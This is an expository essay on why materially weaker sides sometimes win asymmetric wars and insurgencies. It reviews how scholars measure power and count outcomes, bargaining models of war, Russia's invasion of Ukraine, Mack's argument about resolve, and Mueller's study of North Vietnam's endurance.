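# How materially weaker sides win asymmetric wars and insurgencies

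## What an asymmetric war is and how victory is counted

An asymmetric war is one in which one side has far more material power than the other, meaning countable resources for war such as people, troops, weapons and wealth. Since Thucydides, students of international relations have expected the much stronger side to win, and it usually does. Yet France left Algeria in 1962, the United States left Vietnam in 1973 and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989, all without getting what they had fought for, against opponents with far fewer soldiers and far less wealth. This record also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some writers hold that one can predict that a much smarter agent will win without being able to predict its moves.

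How often the weaker side wins depends heavily on how scholars define "weaker" and "wins."

### Insurgency and guerrilla warfare

Asymmetric wars take several forms. A small state with a regular army may fight a large one, as Finland fought the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40. A colonial power may try to conquer a kingdom, as Britain did with the Zulu in 1879. Or a government may face an insurgency, which *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) defines as a protracted violent struggle by a non-state group against the ruling authority, often for independence or greater autonomy. Counterinsurgency is the campaign a government or occupier wages to defeat the insurgents.

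Guerrilla warfare is a way of fighting that is not limited to insurgents. Small mobile groups strike and withdraw, avoid pitched battle, and try to win over at least part of the civilian population. The political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues in *How the Weak Win Wars* that guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population willing to supply them with information, provisions and recruits. The sanctuary may be physical (mountains, swamp, jungle) or political (a weakly defended border, or one that a friendly state controls). Guerrillas aim to wear down the opponent's will to fight, mainly by prolonging the war. Because they cannot hold ground, they leave their farms, towns and families in the opponent's hands, and they stand to lose a great deal if that opponent shows no restraint.

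These categories overlap but are not the same. Rebels sometimes fight a civil war with regular armies and open battles, and Lyall and Wilson exclude such wars from their count unless a guerrilla phase lasted longer than the conventional one. The Gulf War of 1990–91 was clearly asymmetric, but Iraq fought it conventionally, with tanks.

### Who counts as weak

To decide which wars are asymmetric, Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He halves the stronger side's product because a great power has other borders and allies to guard and cannot commit all its forces to one war. A war qualifies if the halved figure is still at least five times the weaker side's product and the war caused an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He excludes the few wars in which the two sides' forces became much closer to equal during the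 fighting, which may remove some cases in which a weak side won by finding a powerful ally.

In 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops. Multiplying the two gives 485 trillion, or 242.5 trillion after halving. North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops, for a product of 4.86 trillion, so the ratio is about 50 to 1. Arreguín-Toft prints 49 to 1 for these two countries alone and 53 to 1 when the allies who sent combat troops are included. The United States committed far less than half its people and forces to Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft accepts this but replies that the measure concerns what a side could have brought to the war.

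When one side leads in both population and troops, multiplying the two leads gives a much larger ratio. The United States had roughly ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops, which multiply to a hundred to one. Likewise, a state with a little over three times its opponent's population and a little over three times its troops reaches 10 to 1 before halving and 5 to 1 after it. The list therefore runs from mismatches on the scale of Vietnam down to wars in which the stronger side outnumbered the weaker by about three to one. That is still a large advantage, but much smaller than "five to one" or "ten to one" suggests.

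The measure also leaves out technology, wealth and training. Gross national product might serve better, but states did not keep those figures before the 1920s, and the list begins in 1800. Arreguín-Toft treats technology as a multiplier or divider of power and judges the resulting distortion marginal for the analysis as a whole, but it is substantial in individual cases. Britain and France defeated China in the Second Opium War of 1856–60, Japan defeated China in 1894–95, and Israel defeated its Arab neighbours in six days in 1967. All three wars are listed as failures of the strong side, which makes sense only if the strong sides were China and the Arab coalition. Few people would call these victories of the weak, because the winners had fewer people but much more effective armed forces. Some of the "weak" victories in the totals are of this kind.

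Scholars also disagree about what power ratio makes a war asymmetric. T. V. Paul set it at two to one in a 1994 study of weak states that start wars against stronger ones. Lyall and Wilson call Arreguín-Toft's ratio arbitrary and warn that it may bias the selection of cases. They chose the 286 insurgencies in their own dataset without regard to the power ratio, requiring only that the rebels fought as guerrillas and that at least 1,000 people were killed in battle.

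### The headline record

In the 2005 book that grew out of the article, Arreguín-Toft extended the count to 2003, for a total of 200 wars. The strong side, meaning the one with the larger population multiplied by troop numbers, won 71.5 percent of them, and the weak side won 28.5 percent. However, the strong side's share of wins changed steeply over time.

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the strong side | Credited to the weak side |
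|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The numbers behind these percentages are small. The weak side's majority in the last period amounts to 22 wars against 21.

The decline also appears in Lyall and Wilson's dataset, nearly half of whose cases are in none of the four standard datasets they drew on. They find that great powers defeated insurgents in almost 81 percent of wars before the First World War and 40 percent after it. For other states, the figures are 80 and 33 percent. They say their list of nineteenth-century wars is surely incomplete, especially for wars in which a state destroyed the rebels and their society so completely that little record remains. Those wars were state victories, so including them would make the decline steeper.

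Explanations of the decline differ. Arreguín-Toft attributes it to the match between the two sides' strategies, and Lyall and Wilson attribute it to armies that travel in vehicles and so learn little from civilians. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations of this type. He argues that the political context of counterinsurgency wars changed but their character fundamentally did not, and that the colonial rulers of the nineteenth century fought in a more favourable context. If that is right, the rows of the table are not directly comparable, and the 51.2 percent reflects the politics of the decades after 1950 as much as the odds facing a weak side in general.

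The count also depends on when a scholar judges the outcome. The table covers 198 wars, of which strong sides won 141, while the overall figure of 71.5 percent covers 200 wars, of which they won 143. The two extra wars are Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, so both must have been counted as victories for the United States. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's book still describes the United States as having won in Afghanistan in a few months, although the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. The same kind of error can also count against strong sides. The list records the Chechen war of 1994–96 as a Russian defeat, but Russia invaded again in 1999 and recovered the territory.

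### What counts as losing

In the best-known modern cases, the stronger side's army was not beaten in the field. By Arreguín-Toft's account, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the war went on for four more years, American opinion turned against it, and the troops went home. In Algeria, French forces used torture to defeat the insurgents quickly in the Battle of Algiers in 1957. News of the brutality provoked opposition in France and resistance in Algeria, which became independent five years later. Reviewing Arreguín-Toft's book for the French Ministry of Defence, Adrien Schu focuses on its concession about 1969. He argues that if the Vietnamese communists had lost the military contest and still got what they wanted, the two sides' willingness to go on fighting must have decided the war.

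For a strong side fighting abroad, losing has usually meant withdrawing without achieving its aims, while keeping its army, territory and government. A government that loses to insurgents at home can be driven from power, as the Chinese Nationalists were on the mainland in 1949 and Fulgencio Batista was in Cuba in 1959. The datasets code both kinds of defeat the same way.

Lyall and Wilson take account of the gap between battles and outcomes by ignoring battlefield results altogether. Casualty ratios and the pace of rebel recruitment play no part in their coding. They ask what the state conceded:

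- The state wins if it destroys the insurgents' organisation, or if the war ends without political concessions. Britain's war against the Boers in 1899–1902 is an example.
- The war is a draw if the state grants some of the insurgents' demands but not all of them. Colombia's M-19 movement disarmed in return for a place in politics as a legal party, and rebels in Djibouti laid down their arms for two seats in the cabinet.
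- The state loses if it concedes everything or nearly everything, as Britain did in Aden in 1967.

Classifying a war as a draw takes considerable judgement. For example, a government that persuades an armed movement to disarm and stand for election might reasonably call the result a success.

Arreguín-Toft uses two categories where Lyall and Wilson use three. He codes a war as 1 if the strong side won and 0 otherwise, which groups stalemates and wars still under way with victories of the weak. This is defensible because he assumes that the strong side is the attacker, and an attacker with a huge advantage who ends up with a stalemate has failed to turn power into results. But the weak side may not have got what it wanted either, and the column heading "weak actor" can lead readers to think it did.

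Among wars that began in 1950 or later, the 2001 list has 21 victories for the strong side and 23 zeros, so strong sides won 48 percent. The zeros include the Korean War of 1950–53, the Kashmir war of 1965 and the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, all of which stopped at a ceasefire with no clear victor. Without them, the figure is 21 of 41 wars, or 51 percent. That three-point shift is enough to undo the claim that weak sides now win most asymmetric wars. A safer statement is that since 1950 the strong side has won about half the time.

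Coding matters much more for insurgencies, because so many of them end in a bargain. Lyall and Wilson count draws as losses when they chart the state's declining success, but their averages can be used to separate the two roughly. If a loss scores 0, a draw 1 and a win 2, the average for wars after 1918 is about 1, so states won about as often as they lost. Since they won outright in about 35 percent of cases, they must have lost in about 35 percent and drawn in about 30 percent. Counting draws as losses therefore raises the states' loss rate from about 35 to about 65 percent.

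| Treatment of draws, insurgencies after 1918 | State's share | Insurgents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Draws count against the state | 35% | 65% |
| Draws left out | 50% | 50% |
| Draws count against the insurgents | 65% | 35% |

These estimates are accurate to within a few percentage points, and they still show a long-term decline, though a smaller one. Before the First World War, states won about 80 percent of these wars outright, so they avoided outright defeat in at least 80 percent. Afterwards, they avoided it in about 65 percent. Lyall and Wilson also ran their statistical tests both with draws counted as wins and with draws counted as defeats, and their explanation of the decline held up both times.

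Other researchers who count draws separately get results more favourable to governments. Balcells and Kalyvas, who classify civil wars by how the two sides fight, find that governments tend to win irregular wars, in which weaker rebels use guerrilla methods against a stronger army. Draws are more common in civil wars where the sides are better matched. Their study covers civil wars, but many of the most famous defeats of strong sides, including those in Algeria and Vietnam, happened to armies fighting far from home.

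## The view that superior power predicts the winner

Some wars count as victories for the weaker side only because of how scholars measure power. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, China was stronger than Britain and France in the Second Opium War, which it lost. Scholars who think that power usually decides wars would say that the stronger side did win, and that the measure was wrong about which side that was.

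### Net resources and the Opium Wars

The political scientist Michael Beckley makes this case in *The Power of Nations* (2018). Most measures of power are gross measures, which add up what a country has, such as its output or its soldiers, and ignore what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its people. A large, poor country can have an enormous economy but consume nearly all of its output, and its huge army may be busy keeping order at home. Beckley argues that net resources, which are what a country has left after these costs, matter most in a contest with another state.

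No government keeps accounts of its net resources, so Beckley estimates them by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, by its GDP per head. GDP represents size, and GDP per head represents efficiency. Since GDP is population times GDP per head, the result equals population times the square of GDP per head. This gives wealth per person much more weight than population, so a country with a quarter of its opponent's population gets the same score if its GDP per head is twice as high.

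China lost two wars to Britain despite having a larger population and economy. Britain fought the first, in 1839–42, to protect its merchants' trade, much of it in opium, and China had to cede Hong Kong and open five ports. Britain fought the second alongside France in 1856–60, and an Anglo-French army entered Beijing. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1850 China had about fifteen times Britain's population and four times its GDP. But most of that output went to keeping some 400 million people alive, and during the second war the Chinese government was also fighting the Taiping rebels, who held much of the lower Yangtze valley.

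On Maddison's figures, China's GDP in 1850 was four times Britain's, but the average Briton was about four times as rich as the average Chinese person, so the two countries were level in net resources. By 1870 Britain was about three times ahead. The measure therefore favours Britain by the time of the second war, but it would probably still have put China somewhat in front in 1839, when the first war began. It is better at explaining why China's size misled people than at predicting the winner of the first war. The estimates are also rough, because neither country kept national accounts at the time.

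Beckley tested net resources as a measure of power on international disputes and wars over roughly the past two centuries. The side with more net resources won about 70 percent of the disputes and nearly 80 percent of the wars. Gross measures, including GDP alone, were less accurate. Beckley did not tune any weights to fit the results, but anyone designing a measure of power today already knows who won past wars such as the Opium Wars, and that knowledge could influence the design.

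An earlier study by Beckley had similar results. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that across 381 battles fought since 1900, income per head was the best single predictor of the winner, while counts of material resources did no better than a coin toss. However, the study covered battles rather than wars, and the United States lost the war in Vietnam despite winning its battles.

### How much better than guessing

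The usual measure of power in research on war is the Composite Indicator of National Capability. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is its average share of the world total across the six. The capability ratio between two countries is one country's score divided by the sum of both. If one has 6 percent of the world's capabilities and the other has 2 percent, the first has a capability ratio of 0.75.

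In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning, in which a computer fits a prediction rule to past cases, to build a new measure from the same data. This measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, was roughly ten times better than the ratio at predicting outcomes.

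Carroll and Kenkel's score uses the same six numbers as the standard index but predicts much better, because it lets some components matter more than others. The standard index weights them equally, so a country's share of the world's steel always counts as much as its share of the world's soldiers. Carroll and Kenkel enter the components separately and combine the predictions of several models. A flexible method can also fit chance patterns in past cases, so a fair test uses cases left out of the fitting. When Carroll and Kenkel replaced the standard measure with their score in 18 earlier analyses of pairs of states, the fit usually improved both on the cases used for fitting and on those left out.

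"Ten times better" sounds more impressive than it may be. Forecasters often measure the gain from a prediction method by comparing its error with that of a simple benchmark. The documentation of a forecasting package, macroforecast's *Relative metrics*, gives a common version:

gain = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of the benchmark)

A gain of 0 means that the model predicts no better than the benchmark, and a gain of 1 means that it makes no errors. For example, if every war has a winner and the benchmark forecaster always gives each side a 50 percent chance, that forecaster is off by 0.5 every time, for an average squared error of 0.25. A second forecaster uses a measure that identifies the winner 70 percent of the time, and so gives the favoured side a 70 percent chance. This forecaster is off by 0.3 in seven cases out of ten and by 0.7 in the other three, for an average squared error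 of 0.21. The gain is 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 16 percent.

| Share of winners picked correctly | Wrong picks avoided, compared with a coin toss | Gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 10% | 1% |
| 66% | 32% | 10% |
| 70% | 40% | 16% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% |

On this scale, a measure that picks 66 percent of winners has ten times the gain of one that picks 55 percent. The table is only an illustration, and Carroll and Kenkel's task is harder because their score also has to predict stalemates, the most common result of disputes. But the table shows that their finding is compatible with Beckley's, because the standard ratio can be nearly useless while a measure ten times as good still misses about three winners in ten.

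Mark Souva's index of material military power (2023), which covers 1865 to 2019, is another attempt to replace the standard measure. It focuses on military assets and leaves out general resources such as steel and city populations. This brings it closer to what armies fight with, but it does not measure how many more forces a country could build once a war has begun.

*The Balance of Power and War* reports that all these measures are strongly correlated and that the choice among them should make little difference to most research. If Beckley is right, the choice matters most for large, poor countries, because gross measures overstate their power.

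### Disputes, interstate wars and insurgencies

A militarized interstate dispute, by the standard definition given in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023), is a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force short of war against another. A naval standoff over fishing rights can qualify. In many disputes neither side commits much of its strength, so total strength is unsurprisingly a poor guide to the result. Interstate wars draw on far more of each side's strength, and in Beckley's test power predicted the outcomes of wars better than those of disputes.

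Even in wars between states, who won is often a matter of judgement. The newsletter Abroad Review's *How do wars end* counts 52 interstate wars between 1946 and 2023. Fighting in these wars ended 72 times, 39 times by military means (including fighting that petered out) and 33 times through diplomacy.

Insurgencies are largely missing from these tests. The standard index covers states, so it has no score for the Taliban or for Algeria's National Liberation Front. Yet most modern wars take place inside states. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) counts 191 civil wars, five times the number of interstate wars in the same period, so Beckley's figure of nearly 80 percent applies to the less common kind of war. The civil wars averaged about 21,000 battle deaths, 4.5 times fewer than the interstate wars, and lasted three and a half years, 1.7 times longer.

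In studies of insurgencies, power predicts the winner much less well. In Lyall and Wilson's data, states' success against insurgents fell steeply after the First World War, for great powers and other states alike. Great powers have much more of everything that the indexes count, yet their win rate was only one percentage point higher than other states' before that war and seven points higher after it. The comparison is crude, because great powers often fought far from home and other states mostly did not. Still, if resources decided these wars, one would expect a wider gap between the two groups, and no steep decline in both as the industrial world grew richer. In her research on war aims, Patricia Sullivan likewise finds that relative capabilities matter less when victory depends on the opponent's cooperation.

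### Conflicts that end without a war

Every count of wars leaves out the conflicts in which one side gave way without fighting. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and territory from Finland. The three Baltic states yielded, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer. Finland refused and fought. Only the Finnish case appears in lists of wars, although Soviet power arguably achieved more against the three states that did not fight.

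This is a selection effect, because the wars we observe are not a random sample of the conflicts that could have been fought. A bargaining example in Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) helps show how it works. Gartzke adapts the example from James Fearon, who asked in a 1995 article why states fight at all when war destroys part of what they are fighting over.

Two states must divide $100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, but each side pays $20 for the war. If each is equally likely to win, each can expect $30 from fighting, which is $50 minus the $20 spent on the war. Any division that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than war.

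If the stronger state has a 90 percent chance of winning a war over $100, and fighting costs each side $20, it can expect to gain $70 ($90 minus $20). The weaker state can expect to lose $10 ($10 minus $20), so it would do better to hand over the whole $100. If both sides know the odds, the stronger state gets everything without fighting, and its success doesn't appear in any list of wars.

In this account, war starts only if a state has hidden information. Gartzke supposes that one state does not know how much the other minds the costs of fighting. The second state has an incentive to claim that it minds very little, so the first learns nothing by asking. The first state makes the largest demand that an average opponent would accept. Opponents that mind the costs less than average fight, and the rest give in. As a result, the states that fight are disproportionately those that are unusually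 willing to bear costs.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose a strong state has 100 confrontations with weaker ones. In 80 of them, everyone can see that it would win nine wars out of ten. Seventy of those opponents yield and ten fight, and the strong state wins nine of the ten wars. In the other 20, the weaker side has a hidden strength that makes the odds even. All 20 fight, and each side wins ten wars. The strong state has won 19 of 30 wars, or 63 percent, but it got its way in 89 of the 100 confrontations.

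*The Balance of Power and War* offers modest support for the idea that weaker states tend to yield. Among pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, those with a large power gap were less likely to begin an armed confrontation, though the effect was tiny. Carroll and Kenkel compared states' shares of existing benefits with their power and found that conflict is most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has most of the power. This also fits a bargaining account, in which conflict arises when a strong state wants more than it has.

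Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A strong state may stay out of a war it expects to be long and fruitless, and if strong states mostly attack opponents they expect to beat, lists of wars will exaggerate how much power helps. Nineteenth-century empires had a wide choice of targets, which may partly explain why they won so often. Nobody has a complete list of the demands that weak states accepted or the invasions that strong states dropped, so the net size of the distortion is unknown.

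The bargaining account also fits insurgencies less well. A rebel group that lays down its arms has to trust the government to keep its promises once the group can no longer fight. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Gartzke thinks such problems cause few wars between states but notes that they appear to be more prominent in civil wars, where more conflicts are fights to the finish. Rebels may therefore keep fighting even when both sides agree that the odds are against them, so it is risky to dismiss the many insurgent victories over governments as a product of selection.

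### Gartzke's limit on prediction

Gartzke goes further and argues that researchers may get good at identifying which states will have a crisis, but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars. If some visible fact showed which disputes would turn into wars, rational leaders would know it too and adjust their demands. The fact would then change the terms of the deal and would no longer predict war. War must therefore result from whatever the leaders could not foresee, and if they are right on average, their remaining mistakes are random. Gartzke compares the problem to the stock market, where prices already reflect what investors know, so only surprises move them.

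This argument is about why wars start, not who wins them. A variation on the $100 example shows that the start of a war can be hard to predict even when the winner is easy to predict. Suppose the stronger state still has a 90 percent chance of winning, and it demands $95, leaving the weaker state $5. The weaker state can expect $10 from a war, minus its costs of fighting, so it will fight if those costs are under $5. The stronger state cannot see those costs, so it cannot tell whether war is coming. If war does come, however, a prediction that the stronger state will win has a 90 percent chance of being right.

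Part of the argument does apply to outcomes. When military strength is hidden, rather than willingness to bear losses, the two sides go to war because they disagree about who would win. Visible measures of power are then least useful in the wars that are actually fought. This might help explain why even the best measures predict outcomes with so much error. But it gives no reason to think that the measures can't be improved further, and the results of Beckley and of Carroll and Kenkel suggest that the older ones were much less accurate than they could have been.

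The argument also depends on leaders being right on average. If they tend to overrate their own armies, for example, an outsider could learn to predict their mistakes. Gartzke accepts this and says that such consistent errors would need another explanation, such as misperception.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Researchers who forecast conflict have mostly tried to predict where wars will start and how deadly they will be, and much less often how they will end. Dankenbring and Ruhe (2026) write in *Forecasting Peace Agreement Content* that few studies predict when conflicts end and that none had predicted what negotiations produce. They try to forecast what a peace agreement will contain from the course of the fighting. Predicting the winner is a different task, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested such predictions very publicly.

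Every common measure of power favoured Russia. According to World Bank figures for 2021, Russia's GDP was about nine times Ukraine's and its GDP per head about two and a half times, so its lead in net resources was more than twenty to one. Arreguín-Toft's measure gives a ratio of about eight to one, well above his threshold for an asymmetric war.

The experts were even more confident than these measures justified. *Why War Still Surprises*, published in The Bulwark, recounts that General Mark Milley, then the most senior officer in the American armed forces, told Congress shortly before Russia's invasion that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours. He expected 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian battle deaths. Kyiv held, and Russian forces withdrew from the area around it within six weeks. Before 2025 was over, ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, reported 59,600 recorded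 deaths in Ukraine for that year alone, about three times the number Milley expected for the whole war.

One war cannot refute a rule that is right about 80 percent of the time. Russia also seized and held about a fifth of Ukraine, so whether it lost depends on whether the outcome is judged against its original aims or Ukraine's prewar territory. The clearest failure was the experts' near-certainty. *Revenge of the Experts*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, warns that analysts who look at dramatic evidence such as troop movements often forget to ask how similar cases usually turn out. The paper is about predicting whether wars will start, but its advice also applies to predicting who will win. Strong sides have won only about half of asymmetric wars since 1950, so a forecaster who started from that figure would have needed very good reasons to treat a Russian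 victory as settled.

The military historian Phillips O'Brien, who doubted the consensus before the invasion, discusses the mistake in *War and Power* (2025). According to The Bulwark's review, O'Brien doubts that anyone can predict the winner of a particular war by counting troops, ships and aircraft. But he still thinks material power matters, and argues that a state's strength rests on its ability to make advanced equipment in large numbers and keep improving it during a war. Britain's revolutionary battleship HMS Dreadnought was obsolete within eight years of its launch, so the ship itself mattered less than Britain's ability to go on building better ones, which France and Russia could not match. Similarly, Ukraine had almost no capacity to make drones when the invasion began and was making millions by 2024.

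O'Brien adds leadership, a society's commitment to the war, and allies. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, similarly argues that in Ukraine and other cases, readiness, the ability to project power and foreign intervention shape outcomes more decisively than abstract measures of power. Several of these factors are material. A better measure of power could include an army's readiness and the distance to the war, which is easy to look up.

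Allies are harder to include in a forecast. The European Union's GDP in 2021 was about nine times Russia's, so Ukraine was not the weaker side if its backers' economies are counted in full, but those backers committed only part of their resources to the war. Kenkel and Ramsay (2025), in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, argue that a coalition's power is not simply the sum of its members' power, because it also depends on how hard each member tries, and some leave the work to others. The Bulwark notes that the United States severely limited how Ukraine could use American weapons.

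Predictions about the war also partly determined how much help Ukraine would get. Before the invasion, Samuel Charap of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that the United States could do nothing to change the outcome. O'Brien points out that people had used the same belief for years to argue against giving Ukraine modern weapons.

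## The view that greater resolve decides

States seldom put all their power into a war. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, the United States had about half a million soldiers there, roughly a quarter of one percent of its population. Some scholars therefore look less at how much power a side has than at how much of it the side is willing to use, and for how long. They call this resolve, or cost tolerance, meaning how much a side will endure before it gives up its aim.

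### Mack's argument

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) gave the classic version of this view. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. When the Vietnamese took up guerrilla war after 1946, France sent nearly 200,000 troops and still lost.

The argument starts from the weaker side's inability to invade its opponent's country. Vietnamese guerrillas could not invade France, so no defeat in Indochina could physically prevent the French from raising and sending another army. Only a political decision in Paris could stop them. To win, the guerrillas had to destroy what Mack calls the stronger side's political capability to wage war.

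The same fact limits the stronger side's interest in the war. Nobody in Paris expected Vietnamese troops in the streets, whereas the Vietnamese already lived under occupation. Mack concludes that such a war is total for the weaker side and limited for the stronger one. The weaker side therefore automatically puts the fighting before everything else, while the stronger side weighs it against welfare spending, low taxes and the careers of politicians with other priorities. If the war continues for long, the stronger side's government may have to raise taxes or conscript young men, and the people affected will ask why they should make the sacrifice.

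Soldiers also weigh what is at stake. American troops fought well in the Second World War, but in the last years of the Vietnam War many deserted, some mutinied, and some murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols. Mack thinks moral judgement also depends on the stakes. The Allied bombing of Dresden caused little outrage in Britain, while the use of napalm and defoliants in Vietnam caused a great deal in the United States. In his view, Americans objected more because their own survival was not in question, not because they were more humane than the British.

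The weaker side therefore has to survive and keep inflicting losses. Those losses of soldiers and equipment matter only if they lead to political conflict in the stronger country. In 1954 the Vietnamese destroyed a French force at Dien Bien Phu that made up about 3 percent of France's troops in Indochina. Although the United States was paying for most of the war by then, the defeat left the French government unable to continue.

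An army that spreads out to hold territory is vulnerable to attack everywhere, while one that concentrates leaves most of the country unguarded. A much larger army could avoid both problems, but it would provoke more opposition at home, and withdrawing soldiers to calm that opposition weakens the army's position. Mack takes this dilemma from Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese commander Vo Nguyen Giap.

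Mack argues that the quarrel over the war takes up time and goodwill that politicians need for other purposes. Support then shifts from the factions that want to fight on to those that want to leave. He does not argue that the whole public slowly tires, or that leaders come to see the war as wrong.

### France in Algeria

Algeria is the case Mack follows most closely. It was legally part of France and home to about a million European settlers. When the National Liberation Front began its revolt in November 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that "the only negotiation is war." The army's first reprisals turned much of the Muslim population against France, which the rebels had failed to do alone. France then sent more troops, eventually 400,000, and used harsher methods. It also offered reforms that might have satisfied the rebels at the start, but by then they were demanding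 far more.

The rebels never regained the military initiative after losing the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but President Charles de Gaulle conceded everything they had originally asked for. In April 1962 about nine in ten voters in metropolitan France approved the settlement. According to Mack, most French people still had little sympathy for the rebels but had turned against the war because of the deaths, expense and political instability it caused France. The war had brought down France's constitution in 1958, and a group of generals attempted a coup in 1961. In the last months of the war, the French army was hunting terrorists from among the settlers it had gone to war to protect.

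The Algerian war fits Mack's account of how a strong side loses better than it fits the claim that a strong side has little at stake. Few colonial powers had more to lose than France, which had a million citizens living in Algeria, and prospectors found oil in the Sahara in 1956. Mack explains this by distinguishing the settlers, who had everything at stake, from the population of mainland France, which did not. Settlers delay a withdrawal, but they cannot prevent one once the mainland population wants the war to end.

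### An illustrative model

A simple model makes the logic easier to examine. The numbers are invented. Suppose each side quits when its accumulated costs exceed the value it places on its aim:

years a side will fight = value of its aim ÷ its cost per year

Suppose the strong side values its aim at 10 and suffers losses of 1 a year. It quits after 10 years, when its losses equal the value of its aim. If the weak side values its aim at 100 and suffers losses of 8 a year, it can last 12.5 years. The weak side outlasts its opponent despite losing eight times as much each year, because it values its aim ten times as much.

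A third limit is the time the strong side needs to destroy the weak side's capacity to fight. A rebel movement with no fighters left has lost, however determined it was. The weak side wins only if the strong side's patience runs out before either of the other two limits is reached.

| Case | Strong side quits after | Weak side quits after | Weak side destroyed after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
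| Rebels are hard to find | 10 years | 12.5 years | 20 years | Weak side |
| Rebels are easy to find | 10 years | 12.5 years | 6 years | Strong side |
| Strong side values its aim at 15 | 15 years | 12.5 years | 20 years | Strong side |
| Strong side doubles its effort | 5 years | 6.25 years | 10 years | Weak side |

In the last row, the strong side suffers twice the losses each year and does twice as much damage. All three limits halve, so it is defeated in half the time. Escalation helps the strong side only if it increases the harm to the opponent, or the destruction of the opponent's forces, faster than it increases the strong side's own losses.

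The model leaves out a good deal. A sensible government would ignore its past losses and ask whether the chance of winning justified further ones. And if both sides knew the numbers in the first row, the strong side would not start a war it would abandon after ten years. As in Gartzke's account of why wars begin, someone must have misjudged something. Mack thinks it is usually the strong side, which expects to win so quickly that it hardly considers how long it is willing to fight.

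### North Vietnam's breaking point

American planners in 1965 used much the same logic as the model. Mueller (1980) shows in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* that in all their plans they assumed North Vietnam would give up the war in the South, at least for a while, once it had suffered enough. They had precedents, since communist guerrillas had faded away in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines, and in Korea the communist side had settled for the prewar line. Late in 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty.

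To find out how unusual North Vietnam's endurance was, Mueller estimated the communists' battle deaths as a share of their prewar population and compared the result with figures for 100 international wars since 1816. Hardly any of the hundreds of participants had lost as much as 2 percent. The last row below shows the same calculation for the 46,498 Americans killed in action in Vietnam.

| Side and war | Battle deaths as share of prewar population |
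|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War (1932–35) | 5.6% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% each |
| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese communists, 1965–74 | 2.5–3% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| United States, Second World War | 0.3% |
| United States, Vietnam | 0.02% |

The Vietnamese figure is uncertain. The official American count was 950,765 communist dead, but officers had good reason to exaggerate, and a Pentagon review of captured documents suggested that the count was at least 30 percent too high. Mueller estimated 500,000 to 600,000, close to the half million that Giap conceded in a 1969 interview. *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter in a history of the war, warns that most available statistics are problematic, except those on American troop numbers and casualties. In 1995 the Vietnamese government reported 1.1 million military dead since 1954,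 about twice Mueller's estimate.

The population figure is also partly a guess. Mueller used 20 million, counting the North's 16 million people and those of the South's 14 million who were loyal to the communists. Dividing by the full 30 million instead gives 1.7 to 2 percent, still a larger share than Japan lost before it surrendered.

Mueller concludes that the American plan was a reasonable mistake, because almost no state had accepted such losses when its survival was not at stake. Nobody knows where the breaking point was. It might have been only slightly higher, at 4 or 5 percent of the population, or close to extermination.

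The two American rows of the table are good evidence for Mack's argument. The United States suffered more than ten times as many deaths per head in the Second World War as in Vietnam, and it did not give up. Its tolerance for losses evidently depended on what it thought it was fighting for. The communists' deaths per head in Vietnam were more than a hundred times those of the United States. If battle deaths were the only losses that mattered, the model would imply that the communists valued their aim more than a hundred times as highly as the United States valued its own.

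Why they valued it so much is less clear. Mack derives the weaker side's resolve from the threat to its survival, but Mueller points out that North Vietnam could have stopped fighting at any time and kept its state, an option that Japan did not have in 1945. In a comment on Mueller's article, Richard Betts replied that the communists regarded the South as part of their own country, so unification may have been close to an absolute goal. Mueller largely agreed about its importance but also emphasised organisation. Interviews with prisoners had found extraordinary morale, which the communists maintained with strict discipline and sessions of self-criticism. If that is right, resolve depends partly on organisation, and nobody can infer it from the balance of power alone.

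The value of an aim can also change during a war. Mueller argues that South Vietnam mattered less to the United States after late 1965, when the Indonesian communists were crushed and China turned inward during the Cultural Revolution. A communist victory in Saigon no longer seemed likely to set off others across Asia. In the model's terms, American patience was shrinking both because the costs were rising and because the aim was losing value.

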